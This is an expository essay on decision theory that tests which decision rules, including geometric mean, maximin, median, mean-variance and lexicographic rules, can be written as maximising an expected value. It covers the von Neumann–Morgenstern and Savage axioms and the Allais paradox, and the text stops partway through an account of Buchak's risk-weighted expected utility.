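# Can a decision rule be rewritten as maximising an expected value, and is the quantity a utility?

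## What it means to represent a decision rule as an expectation

Decision theory studies how people should rank their options when they are unsure what each will lead to. Under the standard theory, they should maximise expected utility, which means giving each possible result a number, multiplying it by the result's probability, adding up the products, and picking the option with the highest total. Plenty of serious advice about risk takes a different form. An investor may aim for the fastest long-run growth of capital, a debtor with a bill due on Friday may care only about the chance of having the money by then, and a cautious planner may compare options by their worst results. Only some of these rules can be rewritten as maximising a weighted average of this kind.

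An outcome is what a person ends up with, described as finely as the analysis requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The possible outcomes are getting wet, staying dry but having to carry the umbrella, and staying dry with free hands. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella is a lottery with a single outcome, staying dry but having to carry it, which has probability 1.

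Once the outcomes have numbers, a lottery's expected value is the sum of each number times its probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and getting wet scores 0, being dry but encumbered scores 5, and being dry and free scores 10. Then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, because the expected value weighs how much better it is to be free than encumbered when it stays dry against how much worse it is to get wet when it rains.

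A random variable is any number that depends on how the uncertainty turns out. Examples are final wealth, the logarithm of final wealth, and a number that equals 1 if the debtor can pay on Friday and 0 otherwise. In the framework of Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part I*, every option together with a scoring of outcomes produces a random variable, whose value in each possible state of the world is the score of the option's outcome in that state. "Derived random variable" is a neutral name for a number computed this way, and it leaves open whether the number measures anything a person feels or wants.

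A preference ordering ranks the available options from worst to best, with ties allowed. It covers every pair of options and contains no cycles. A representation is a numerical formula that ranks the options exactly as the ordering does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that every such ordering of a finite set of options has a representation, because we can number the places from the bottom up. For the representation to be an expectation, the score of a lottery must also equal the probability-weighted average of the scores of its outcomes, and not every ordering allows that.

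### A worked example

Someone must choose between two options. Option A leaves them with £50 or £200 on the toss of a fair coin. Option B leaves them with £110 for sure. Each amount is the person's entire final wealth.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Final wealth | £50 or £200, equal chances | £110 for sure |
| Mean | £125 | £110 |
| Geometric mean | £100 | £110 |
| Expected natural logarithm | 4.61 | 4.70 |

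The geometric mean is the product of the amounts, each raised to the power of its probability. For two equally likely amounts, this is the square root of their product, so for 50 and 200 it is 100. The last row is the average of the amounts' natural logarithms, which for 50 and 200 are 3.91 and 5.30, giving 4.61. A has the higher mean, but B is higher on the other two measures.

Those two will always agree with each other, as long as every amount is positive. Take an option that pays x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and write G for its geometric mean. Logarithms turn products into sums and powers into multiples, so

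ln G = p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + …

The right-hand side is the expected logarithm, so an option's expected logarithm is the logarithm of its geometric mean (ln 100 is 4.61, ln 110 is 4.70). A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the two measures rank options the same way. The economist Paul Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, called the two equivalent while arguing against a popular case for maximising either. If an option might leave nothing, its geometric mean is zero, but the logarithm of zero has no finite value, so the formula needs an extra convention for that case.

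The logarithm preserves order, so applying it to a finished score doesn't change the ranking, and ln 125 is still greater than ln 110. Applying it to each outcome before averaging can change the ranking, because it changes the values being averaged. In pounds, the rise from £110 to £200 is larger than the fall to £50 (90 against 60). In logarithms, the rise is smaller than the fall (0.60 against 0.79), so at even odds the possible fall outweighs the possible rise. The two rules would still disagree if option B paid any sum between £100 and £125.

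Multiplying every score by the same positive number before averaging, or adding the same constant to each, never alters a ranking by expectation. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, doesn't change which days had the higher average temperature. Base-10 logarithms therefore work as well as natural ones. No other changes to the scores before averaging preserve the rankings of all lotteries. More generally, StrivingForLegibility (2024) states in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* that any increasing function of the final scores keeps the ranking, but only this kind of rescaling also keeps each score equal to its own expected value.

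The stipulation about final wealth affects which option ranks higher. Ranking by geometric mean goes back to *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1954; first printed in Latin in 1738), which starts by adding each possible gain to what the person already owns. If the chooser has £1,000 in savings, A leads to £1,050 or £1,200, with a geometric mean of about £1,122, and B leads to £1,110, so A now ranks higher. In Bernoulli's example, a gambler who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on an even bet. The geometric mean of the two outcomes, 50 and 150 ducats, is under 87, so taking this fair bet is equivalent to losing more than 13 ducats. For a gambler who starts with 200 ducats, it is equivalent to losing a little over 6.

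### An ordering and a rule

A decision rule takes a person's tastes and beliefs, whatever they are, and returns an ordering of the options, whereas ranking B above A is just one such ordering. Bernoulli's paper contains both a rule of this kind and the logarithm. The rule is to average the utility of the possible gains. It leaves the utility curve open because people's circumstances differ. For example, a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would. The logarithm describes one set of tastes to which the rule can be applied, and it follows from the hypothesis that, for most people, a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth they already have.

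Finding a formula that fits one choice proves very little about the rule behind it. Choosing B over A maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. It also maximises the expectation of minus one divided by wealth, and of a score that is 1 for anyone who ends with at least £100 and 0 for everyone else. Someone who considers only worst cases would choose B too, since its worst case is £110 and A's is £50. An observer could truthfully describe that person's choice as maximising expected logarithmic wealth, but this wouldn't show whether the worst-case rule is an expectation in general.

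In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern say that one decision rule represents another if every input of the second can be translated into an input of the first, with tastes and beliefs unchanged, so that both rules return the same ordering. Without the restriction on tastes and beliefs, one could describe the user of any rule as a user of another by crediting them with different tastes. Even replacing pounds by their logarithm may fail this standard, because if pounds correctly record a person's tastes, the logarithm preserves the order of the outcomes but changes the gaps between them. Chu and Halpern have a separate, looser notion for translations that must preserve only the order.

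### Three claims about being an expectation

The statement that some rule "is really an expectation" can mean three different things.

1. One fixed function of the outcome serves for all options. Given a person's tastes and beliefs, there is a single function u such that the rule ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when its expected value of u is at least as high.
2. The function may also depend on the option or its setting. Ending up with £50 may receive one number in one choice and a different number in another.
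3. Averaging itself changes its meaning. The outcomes keep their numbers, but some other operation takes the place of multiplying by probabilities and adding.

Ranking by geometric mean meets the demand for a fixed function, with the logarithm as u. The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, does not, and a few lines of arithmetic show why. Maximin ranks option A level with a certain £50, because the worst result is the same in both. If a fixed u existed, then half of u(50) plus half of u(200) would have to equal u(50), which is possible only if u(200) equals u(50). But maximin also ranks a certain £200 above a certain £50, so u(200) must be greater than u(50). No function can satisfy both conditions. (Axioms on the ordering settle in general when a fixed function exists.)

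Maximin can be written as an expectation if an outcome's score can depend on the whole option. We can score each outcome by the worst result in its option. The £50 and the £200 in option A then both score 50, so their average is 50, and ranking options by their averages gives exactly the maximin ranking. The formula is literally an expectation, but it is somewhat misleading, because averaging identical scores changes nothing and £200 can score 50 in one option and 200 in another.

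Sometimes the function must also depend on which other options are available. This is true of minimax regret, which ranks options by the most they could fall short of the best alternative, with the smallest shortfall ranked first. Suppose A pays £200 on heads and £50 on tails, B pays £110 either way, and regret is measured in pounds. A can fall short by at most £60 (on tails) and B by at most £90 (on heads), so A ranks higher. If a third option is added that pays £10 on heads and £190 on tails, A can fall short by £140 and B still by at most £90. B now ranks higher, although the payoffs of A and B haven't changed.

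The function can also depend on the setting in less contrived cases. In the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, the function that best fitted people's choices was close to logarithmic when gambles multiplied their wealth and close to linear when gambles added to it or subtracted from it. A fixed function might fit well within either setting but fail across both. A theorist can also include the setting in the description of the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of cycles in preference, the philosopher John Broome holds that if the context of a choice affects how a person sees an option, the description of the option should reflect it. "£50" and "£50 when £110 was available" then become two outcomes, and a function that varied with the setting over the shorter list of outcomes can be fixed over the longer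 one. People disagree about whether this redescription offers any insight or only relabels the outcomes.

Redefining the average is an equally old idea. Leonhard Euler, in *The True Valuation of the Risk in Games* (published in 1862, long after his death), gave the same geometric-mean rule as Bernoulli and described it in two ways. One multiplies the amounts of wealth instead of adding them, and takes a root instead of dividing. The other takes the ordinary average of their logarithms, which gives the same ranking. StrivingForLegibility extends this to other averages, each made by transforming the numbers with an increasing function, averaging them, and then undoing the transformation. Each ranks options in the same order as the ordinary expectation of the transformed numbers, so none produces a ranking that an ordinary expectation could not.

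Chu and Halpern's generalised expected utility goes much further. It lets almost any operations replace addition and multiplication, and lets beliefs take forms other than probabilities. For maximin, the operation "take the smaller of the two" replaces addition, and every event that can happen gets full weight, however unlikely it is. The "sum" of 50 and 200 is then 50. Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation over options has a generalised representation, including relations that contain cycles or leave some options uncompared. They regard this breadth as an advantage because they want a common language for comparing rules and are not recommending one. But it also means that a preference relation doesn't have to meet any conditions to be represented as an expectation in their sense.

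A rule such as maximin can therefore fail to be an expectation of a fixed function and still be one under a more flexible function or a redefined average. Whether the resulting quantity is a utility is a further question, and it arises even for the logarithm. Bernoulli justified the logarithm by the benefit money brings, since a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. Euler reached the same formula from proportion. He argued that someone equally likely to end up with either of two fortunes should value the prospect at their geometric mean, the sum that exceeds the smaller fortune in the same ratio as it falls short of the larger. This derivation needs no premise about satisfaction. Later writers disagree about whether utility measures pleasure, preference, objective goodness or something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*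 (2022) also describes an older dispute between realists and formalists. Realists hold that the function corresponds to something in the world, such as strength of desire, while formalists treat it as a convenient way of writing down preferences.

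## Which rules rank options by the expectation of one fixed function

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which orderings of lotteries match the expectation of one fixed function of the outcome. Such a function exists if and only if the ordering meets four conditions, or axioms, so we can test a rule by checking the axioms instead of searching for a function.

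The theorem covers every lottery over some finite set of outcomes, including every mixture of lotteries. In a mixture of lotteries A and B, a random device picks A with probability p and B otherwise, and then the chosen lottery is run. The two stages count as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. For example, an even mixture of a certain £110 and a coin toss for £50 or £200 is a 0.5 chance of £110 and a 0.25 chance each of £50 and £200.

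### The axioms

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives the classical form of the axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
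4. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with C is at least as good as a mixture of B with C in the same proportions. This must hold for every C, and for every mixture that gives A and B some chance.

An ordering satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u of the outcomes such that A is at least as good as B exactly when A's expected value of u is at least as high as B's. Decision theorists call u a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

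Completeness and transitivity together mean that preferences form an ordering. Any rule that gives each option a single score satisfies both, so testing a rule mostly means checking continuity and independence.

Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, a person would accept some small enough chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* raises the worry that many people think they would never risk their life for $10. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, despite the small chance of being killed.

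The case for independence is that C is the same on both sides. If the random device picks C, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and if it doesn't, the person faces the original choice between A and B. But many people break the axiom in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and don't seem irrational for it.

### Why the axioms are enough

The proof builds the function u by measuring each outcome against the best and the worst. Suppose the only outcomes are £50, £110 and £200, and the person prefers more money to less. The proof sets u(£200) to 1 and u(£50) to 0. It then sets u(£110) to the probability p for which the person considers a lottery paying £200 with probability p and £50 otherwise exactly as good as a certain £110. For someone who ranks lotteries by their mean, u(£110) is 0.4, because a 0.4 chance of £200 and a 0.6 chance of £50 average £110.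 For someone who ranks them by geometric mean, it is about 0.57.

Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists, and independence guarantees that there is only one, because it implies that a higher chance of £200 is always better. For example, one lottery might give a 0.6 chance of £200 and another a 0.5 chance, with £50 otherwise. The two lotteries share a 0.5 chance of £200 and a 0.4 chance of £50. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, which brings £200 in the first and £50 in the second, so by independence the first is better.

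Now take a lottery with a 0.2 chance of £50, a 0.5 chance of £110 and a 0.3 chance of £200, and suppose the person's number for £110 is 0.57. By independence, we can replace the £110 with the gamble that is exactly as good without making the whole lottery better or worse. Only £50 and £200 are then left, and the overall chance of £200 is 0.3 plus 0.5 × 0.57, or about 0.58. The same replacement works for any lottery. If its outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is exactly as good as a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in which the chance of the best is

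p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

This sum is the expected value of u. Since a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, the lottery with the higher expected value of u ranks higher. If the person is indifferent between all the outcomes, any constant function can serve as u.

Some problems have no best or worst outcome, as when any amount of money is possible. Any two unequal outcomes can then set the scale, for example with £50 at 0 and £200 at 1. If £200 is as good as a 0.8 chance of some larger prize with £50 otherwise, that prize gets 1.25. In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor published a more general theorem that doesn't need a finite list of outcomes. Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility* that they stated continuity purely in terms of mixtures because they wanted to avoid any prior notion of two lotteries being close to each other. In Herstein and Milnor's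 axioms, as set out by Qin and Shubik (2015), independence requires only that if two lotteries are equally good, 50-50 mixtures of each with any third lottery are equally good too.

### The converse, and how far the function is unique

The other half of the theorem takes only a little algebra. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u, and write E(A) for lottery A's expected value. Numbers always compare and never form cycles, so completeness and transitivity hold. If a mixture gives A with probability p and C otherwise, its expected value is

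pE(A) + (1 − p)E(C).

Belavkin's *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) treats this property, linearity in the probabilities, as the core of the theory. It implies independence because, when we compare a mixture of A and C with a mixture of B and C, the term (1 − p)E(C) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving only E(A) and E(B) to compare. It also implies continuity. If B ranks between A and C, the expected value of the mixture of A and C changes linearly from E(C) to E(A) as p rises from 0 to 1, and it equals E(B) when p is (E(B) − E(C)) / (E(A) − E(C)). If E(A) equals E(C), all three lotteries tie and any p works.

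Linearity also shows how much freedom there is in choosing u. Suppose another function v represents the same ordering by its expectation. Each outcome x ties with a gamble that has a chance u(x) of the best outcome and otherwise brings the worst. The two must therefore have the same expected value of v, so

v(x) = u(x) v(best) + (1 − u(x)) v(worst).

Once we know v for the best and worst outcomes, this equation determines it for all the others. So v can differ from u only in its zero point and the size of its unit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes a holiday in Bangkok exactly as much as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok scores 0.75. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok scores 4. On either scale, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.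 Because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, the theorem doesn't let us compare one person's scores with another's.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The probabilities therefore don't have to be given in advance, as they aren't for a mountaineer deciding whether the weather will allow a summit attempt. In Savage's theory, an option is an act, which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If a person's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they rank the acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

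Savage's theory infers which events a person considers more likely from how they bet. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. This inference works only if the preferred bet doesn't depend on the size of the prize and the person values an outcome equally in every state where it might occur, so Savage made both conditions axioms. The sure-thing principle has the same role as the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome must not change which act ranks higher.

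These results require preferences over an enormous range of acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one such act leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which nobody could choose. All the examples below have known probabilities, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to test them.

### Testing the rules

The table applies the axioms to seven ways of ranking lotteries over final wealth. All of them satisfy completeness and transitivity.

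| Rank lotteries by | Continuity | Independence | Fixed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having at least £100 | Holds | Holds | 1 from £100 upwards, otherwise 0 |
| Geometric mean, all amounts positive | Holds | Holds | Logarithm |
| Geometric mean, zero possible | Fails | Fails | None |
| Median | Fails | Fails | None |
| Mean minus half the variance | Holds | Fails | None |
| Worst outcome (maximin) | Fails | Fails | None |
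| Lowest chance of bankruptcy, then highest mean | Fails | Holds | None |

For a debtor who needs £100 by Friday, the variable that equals 1 on success and 0 on failure has an expectation equal to the chance of success. The function jumps from 0 to 1 at £100, but this doesn't break the continuity axiom, which concerns mixing probabilities and has nothing to do with small changes in the amount of money. (If the size of the debt is also uncertain, the variable can instead be the chance that a given amount will cover it.)

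Ranking lotteries by geometric mean is the same as ranking them by expected logarithm, provided that every amount is positive and each lottery has finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, the expected logarithm can fail to be finite. For example, suppose a lottery leaves you with e to the power −2ⁿ pounds with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every amount is positive, but each outcome adds −1 to the expected logarithm, so the sum falls without limit. Setting a positive minimum amount prevents this, and setting a maximum prevents the sum from rising without limit. The expected logarithm can still be finite when there is no maximum. The St Petersburg gamble, which Belavkin describes, pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its mean is infinite, but its geometric mean is only 4 for someone with no other wealth.

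When £0 is a possible outcome, the rule violates continuity and independence even for the simplest lotteries, because any chance of £0 makes the geometric mean zero. A certain £100 ranks between a certain £200 and a certain £0, so continuity requires some mixture of £200 and £0 to tie with it. But the geometric mean of such a mixture is zero unless the chance of £200 is exactly 1, so no mixture ties with £100. The rule violates independence because mixing both £200 and £100 with the same small chance of £0 turns the preference for £200 into a tie.

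Adding £1 to every amount before taking logarithms gives £0 a finite score and produces a fixed function, but it changes the rule. An even chance of £0 or £400 has a geometric mean of zero, so it ranks below a certain £10. With the extra £1, the gamble's expected logarithm is about 3.00 and the certain £10 scores about 2.40, so the gamble ranks higher.

### The median

The median is the amount that a person is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. It is one example of a quantile, and another is the amount a person has a 90% chance of reaching. The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1988 that people might rank options by a quantile instead of an expectation, and choose the option where it is highest. According to *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026), Chambers gave axioms in 2009 for quantiles as summaries of a distribution, and Rostek gave axioms in 2010 for preferences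 that maximise them.

But ranking options by their medians does not obey independence. A lottery that pays £4 with chance 0.6, and nothing otherwise, has a median of £4, so it ranks above a certain £3. Suppose we now offer each option with chance 0.6, and nothing otherwise. The lottery becomes a 0.36 chance of £4, with a median of £0, while the certain £3 becomes a 0.6 chance of £3, with a median of £3. The ranking reverses, although we added the same chance of nothing to both options.

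Calibration fails for the median as well. Suppose we want to find the chance of winning £4, and otherwise nothing, that is as good as a certain £3. The median is £0 if the chance is under a half and £4 if it is over a half. At exactly a half, the usual conventions give £0, £2 or £4, so no chance gives £3. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) identifies the underlying difference from expected utility, which is that a ranking by quantiles stays the same under any rescoring of the outcomes that preserves their order, even if the gaps between the scores change. This insensitivity also gives quantiles a practical advantage, because they are well defined even for distributions whose tails are so extreme that no expectation exists.

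### Mean minus half the variance

Investors often want a high average return and a low variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose someone scores each option by its mean minus half its variance. An even chance of 0 or 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 0.5. A certain 0.5 also scores 0.5. Independence requires an even mixture of two tied options to tie with both. Here the mixture gives a 0.25 chance of 0, a 0.25 chance of 2 and a 0.5 chance of 0.5. Its mean is 0.75 and its variance is 0.5625, so it scores about 0.469, which violates independence.

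The shortfall arises because the variance of an even mixture is the average of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared difference between the two means. The means here are 1 and 0.5, so the difference adds 0.0625 to the variance and takes 0.031 off the score. An even chance of getting either of two equally good lotteries therefore scores lower than getting one of them for certain. The mean and the average square are both expectations, but the variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, and the square of the mean isn't linear in the probabilities.

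The rule can even reject a gamble that can't leave anyone worse off. A 0.1 chance of 10, with 0 otherwise, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so it scores −3.5. A certain 0 scores 0 and therefore ranks above it.

An expectation can penalise spread through a curved function, though not by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Belavkin suggests that expectations ignore risk, comparing an even chance of winning or losing $1 with an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. Both bets have an expected utility of zero if utility equals money, yet the larger one seems riskier. The objection depends on equating utility with money. If someone with $2,000 ranks the bets by the expected logarithm of wealth, the small bet has a geometric mean just under $2,000 and the large one about $1,732, so the large bet ranks lower.

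Mixing tied lotteries is a quick way to catch a failing rule, but some failing rules survive it. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) uses a score of the form

K_a = (1/a) ln E(e^(aX)),

where X is the uncertain amount and E stands for expectation. For any single a other than zero, ranking by K_a passes both axioms, because it is the same as ranking by an expectation (of e^(ax) if a is positive, or of −e^(ax) if a is negative). Now score each option by the average of K₁ and K₋₁. If two lotteries tie, any mixture of them still ties with both. But a 0.25 chance of 4, with 0 otherwise, scores about 1.47 and beats a certain 1. After we mix each evenly with a certain 10, the first scores about 5.14 and the second 5.50. *Monotone additive statistics* proves that a whole family of such averages breaks independence in this way. So even if two rules both pass, a compromise between them may not.

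### Worst cases and strict priorities

The earlier arithmetic showed that maximin does not rank options by the expectation of any fixed function, and the reason is that it violates continuity and independence. Maximin ranks £200 for sure above £110 for sure, and £110 for sure above £50 for sure. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of £200 and £50 to tie with £110. None does, because the worst result of any such mixture is £50 unless the chance of £50 is zero. Independence fails because £200 and £110 tie once each is mixed with the same small chance of £50.

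A lexicographic rule ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. Suppose a firm always prefers the option with the lower chance of bankruptcy, and compares mean wealth only if those chances are equal, counting bankruptcy as £0. This rule satisfies independence, because mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions shrinks the differences between their bankruptcy chances and between their means by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The rule violates continuity, because a certain £110 beats every mixture of £200 and bankruptcy, however small the chance of bankruptcy, but loses to a certain £200.

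The lexicographic rule is further from being an expectation than maximin is, because no numerical score represents it over all lotteries, whereas maximin scores each option by its worst outcome. As Belavkin recounts, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that an ordering of uncountably many options has a numerical representation only if a countable set of them is spread densely enough through the ordering. Here, each possible chance of bankruptcy would need its own stretch of the number line to make room for the different means, and there are uncountably many possible chances, too many to fit. The firm instead applies two expectations in strict order.

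### When a failing rule passes on a smaller set of options

The theorem applies to orderings of all lotteries and their mixtures. A rule that does not rank all lotteries by the expectation of one fixed function may still rank a smaller set that way.

One mean–variance rule ranks options by m − v/2, where m is the mean return and v is its variance. If every option's return x is normally distributed, this is the same as ranking by the expectation of the fixed function −e^(−x), because that expectation equals −e^(−(m − v/2)), which increases with m − v/2.

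Independence cannot be violated within this set, because a mixture of two different normal distributions is generally not normal and so lies outside it. If we allow mixtures, the two formulas can again rank options differently. A normal return with mean 1 and variance 1 ties with a certain 0.5 under both. An even mixture of that return and the certain 0.5 is still worth exactly a certain 0.5 under the exponential function, but it scores 0.469 under mean minus half the variance. A coin toss between 0 and 2 is worth a certain amount of about 0.57 under the exponential function and scores 0.5 under mean minus half the variance.

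The rules that fail continuity can similarly be matched by an expectation if the options are restricted. On a finite list of options whose worst results all differ, maximin agrees with the expectation of −e^(−kx) for any sufficiently large k, because a large k makes the lowest amounts dominate the average. If the firm's wealth always lies between £0 and £1,000, and its chances of bankruptcy come only in whole percentages, it can maximise expected wealth minus a penalty of a little over £100,000 for bankruptcy. An extra percentage point of bankruptcy then lowers the expectation by more than £1,000, which no improvement in mean wealth can outweigh. But k must grow if the worst results can be closer together, and the penalty must grow if the chances can be finer, so no finite value of either is large enough for every lottery.

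### Averages that transform, take the mean and transform back

The geometric mean scores an option in pounds, as the mean and the median do. Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently proved a theorem about scores of this kind in 1930, and Bruno de Finetti extended it in 1931, more than a decade before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, argue that this work anticipated key ideas in the modern theory of rational decisions.

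Mathematicians call the transform-and-undo averages described earlier quasi-arithmetic means. With f as the transforming function, the average of n equally likely amounts is

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹((f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n).

M is the geometric mean when f is the logarithm, and the harmonic mean when f(x) = −1/x. The harmonic mean of £50 and £200 is £80. *Axiomatic characterisation of generalized ψ-estimators* (2024) lists both examples and restricts them to amounts above zero. When f is a person's utility function, M is called the certainty equivalent in decision theory, meaning the certain amount that is exactly as good as the lottery for that person.

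The theorem identifies which averages have this form. It considers an average defined for lists of every length and requires that

- the order of the list makes no difference;
- a list of identical amounts averages to that amount;
- raising any one amount raises the average;
- the average varies continuously with the amounts;
- replacing part of the list with copies of that part's own average leaves the overall average unchanged.

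Quasi-arithmetic means are exactly the averages that meet all of these conditions. *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (Kiss and Shulman, 2026) calls the last condition the replacement axiom. For example, the geometric mean of 2, 8 and 32 is 8. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4, and replacing both numbers with 4 leaves the mean of all three at 8.

Marichal (1998), in *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom*, reports that de Finetti noticed that the median fails the replacement condition. The median of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 is 2. The median of 0, 5 and 6 is 5, but replacing each of those three with 5 gives 1, 2, 5, 5 and 5, which has a median of 5. The minimum, which maximin uses, meets the replacement condition but fails the requirement that raising any amount must raise the average. In a list of £50 and £200, raising the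 £200 leaves the minimum at £50. Marichal notes that an earlier theorem with Fodor required only that raising an amount never lower the average, and the resulting larger family of averages includes the minimum and the maximum.

Replacement closely resembles independence, because under both, exchanging part of a lottery for something equally good leaves the whole equally good. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014), in *Average Utility Maximization*, make the link precise by treating a list of n amounts as a lottery that gives each a probability of 1/n. A 2/5 chance of £8, with £0 otherwise, becomes the list 8, 8, 0, 0, 0. Independence then requires only that if two lists of equal length share an amount, making the same change to it in both does not change which list is better. Lists can represent any probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. *Uniqueness of Nonextensive entropy under Renyi's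 Recipe* credits de Finetti with extending the theorem to all finite probability distributions.

Kiss and Shulman prove that the other conditions imply that the average varies continuously, so this need not be assumed. Kothiyal and colleagues had already dropped the assumption under closely related conditions. They argue that if f had a jump, the midpoint between the values of f at some pair of amounts would fall inside the gap, and no amount of money could then be the average of that pair.

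A rule can rank options by the expectation of a fixed function without corresponding to any average of this kind. The debtor's chance of reaching £100 is the expectation of a function that equals 0 below £100 and 1 from £100 up, so extra money changes the function's value only if it takes the debtor to £100. A coin toss between £50 and £200 gives the debtor a chance of one half, while every certain amount gives a chance of either 0 or 1. No certain amount is therefore exactly as good as the toss, although the rule satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

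## The case that some reasonable rules are not expectations

Most of the rules that failed the von Neumann–Morgenstern test violated the independence axiom. This counts against them only if a sensible person has to obey the axiom, and some economists and philosophers deny that. Their best-known evidence is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### The Allais choices

Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the number.

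| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2 and, when asked separately, L4 to L3. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes how someone might reason. L1 and L2 will both probably pay nothing, and L1 offers five times the prize for a chance only one percentage point smaller. But L4 guarantees $1 million, and the chance of winning more with L3 doesn't make up for the risk of winning nothing.

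Suppose these preferences maximise the expected value of some function u, and write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for its values at the three prizes, in millions. Then

L1 over L2: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

L4 over L3: u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

The two results contradict each other, so no such function exists. The algebra holds whatever the shape of u and whatever u measures, so any derived random variable that depends only on the prize will fail in the same way. The table also shows where the preferences violate independence. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options, and without those tickets L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4.

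Savage thought that people who choose this way are making a mistake, although he had at first reported the same preferences himself. Peter Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recounts Savage's comparison with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man adds a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. But according to Mark Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, defenders of the theory predicted that violations would disappear once someone pointed them out, and experiments fairly convincingly refuted this. A preference that survives explanation may still be irrational, but it is harder to dismiss as a slip.

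### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak thinks the Allais preferences can be rational, and proposes a rule that allows them. It starts from another way of writing the expected utility of a gamble with two outcomes, which is to take the utility of the worse outcome and add the possible gain above it, multiplied by the gain's probability p. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is a "risk function" that never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. For a gamble with more outcomes, we list them from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and write Pᵢ for the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

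u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

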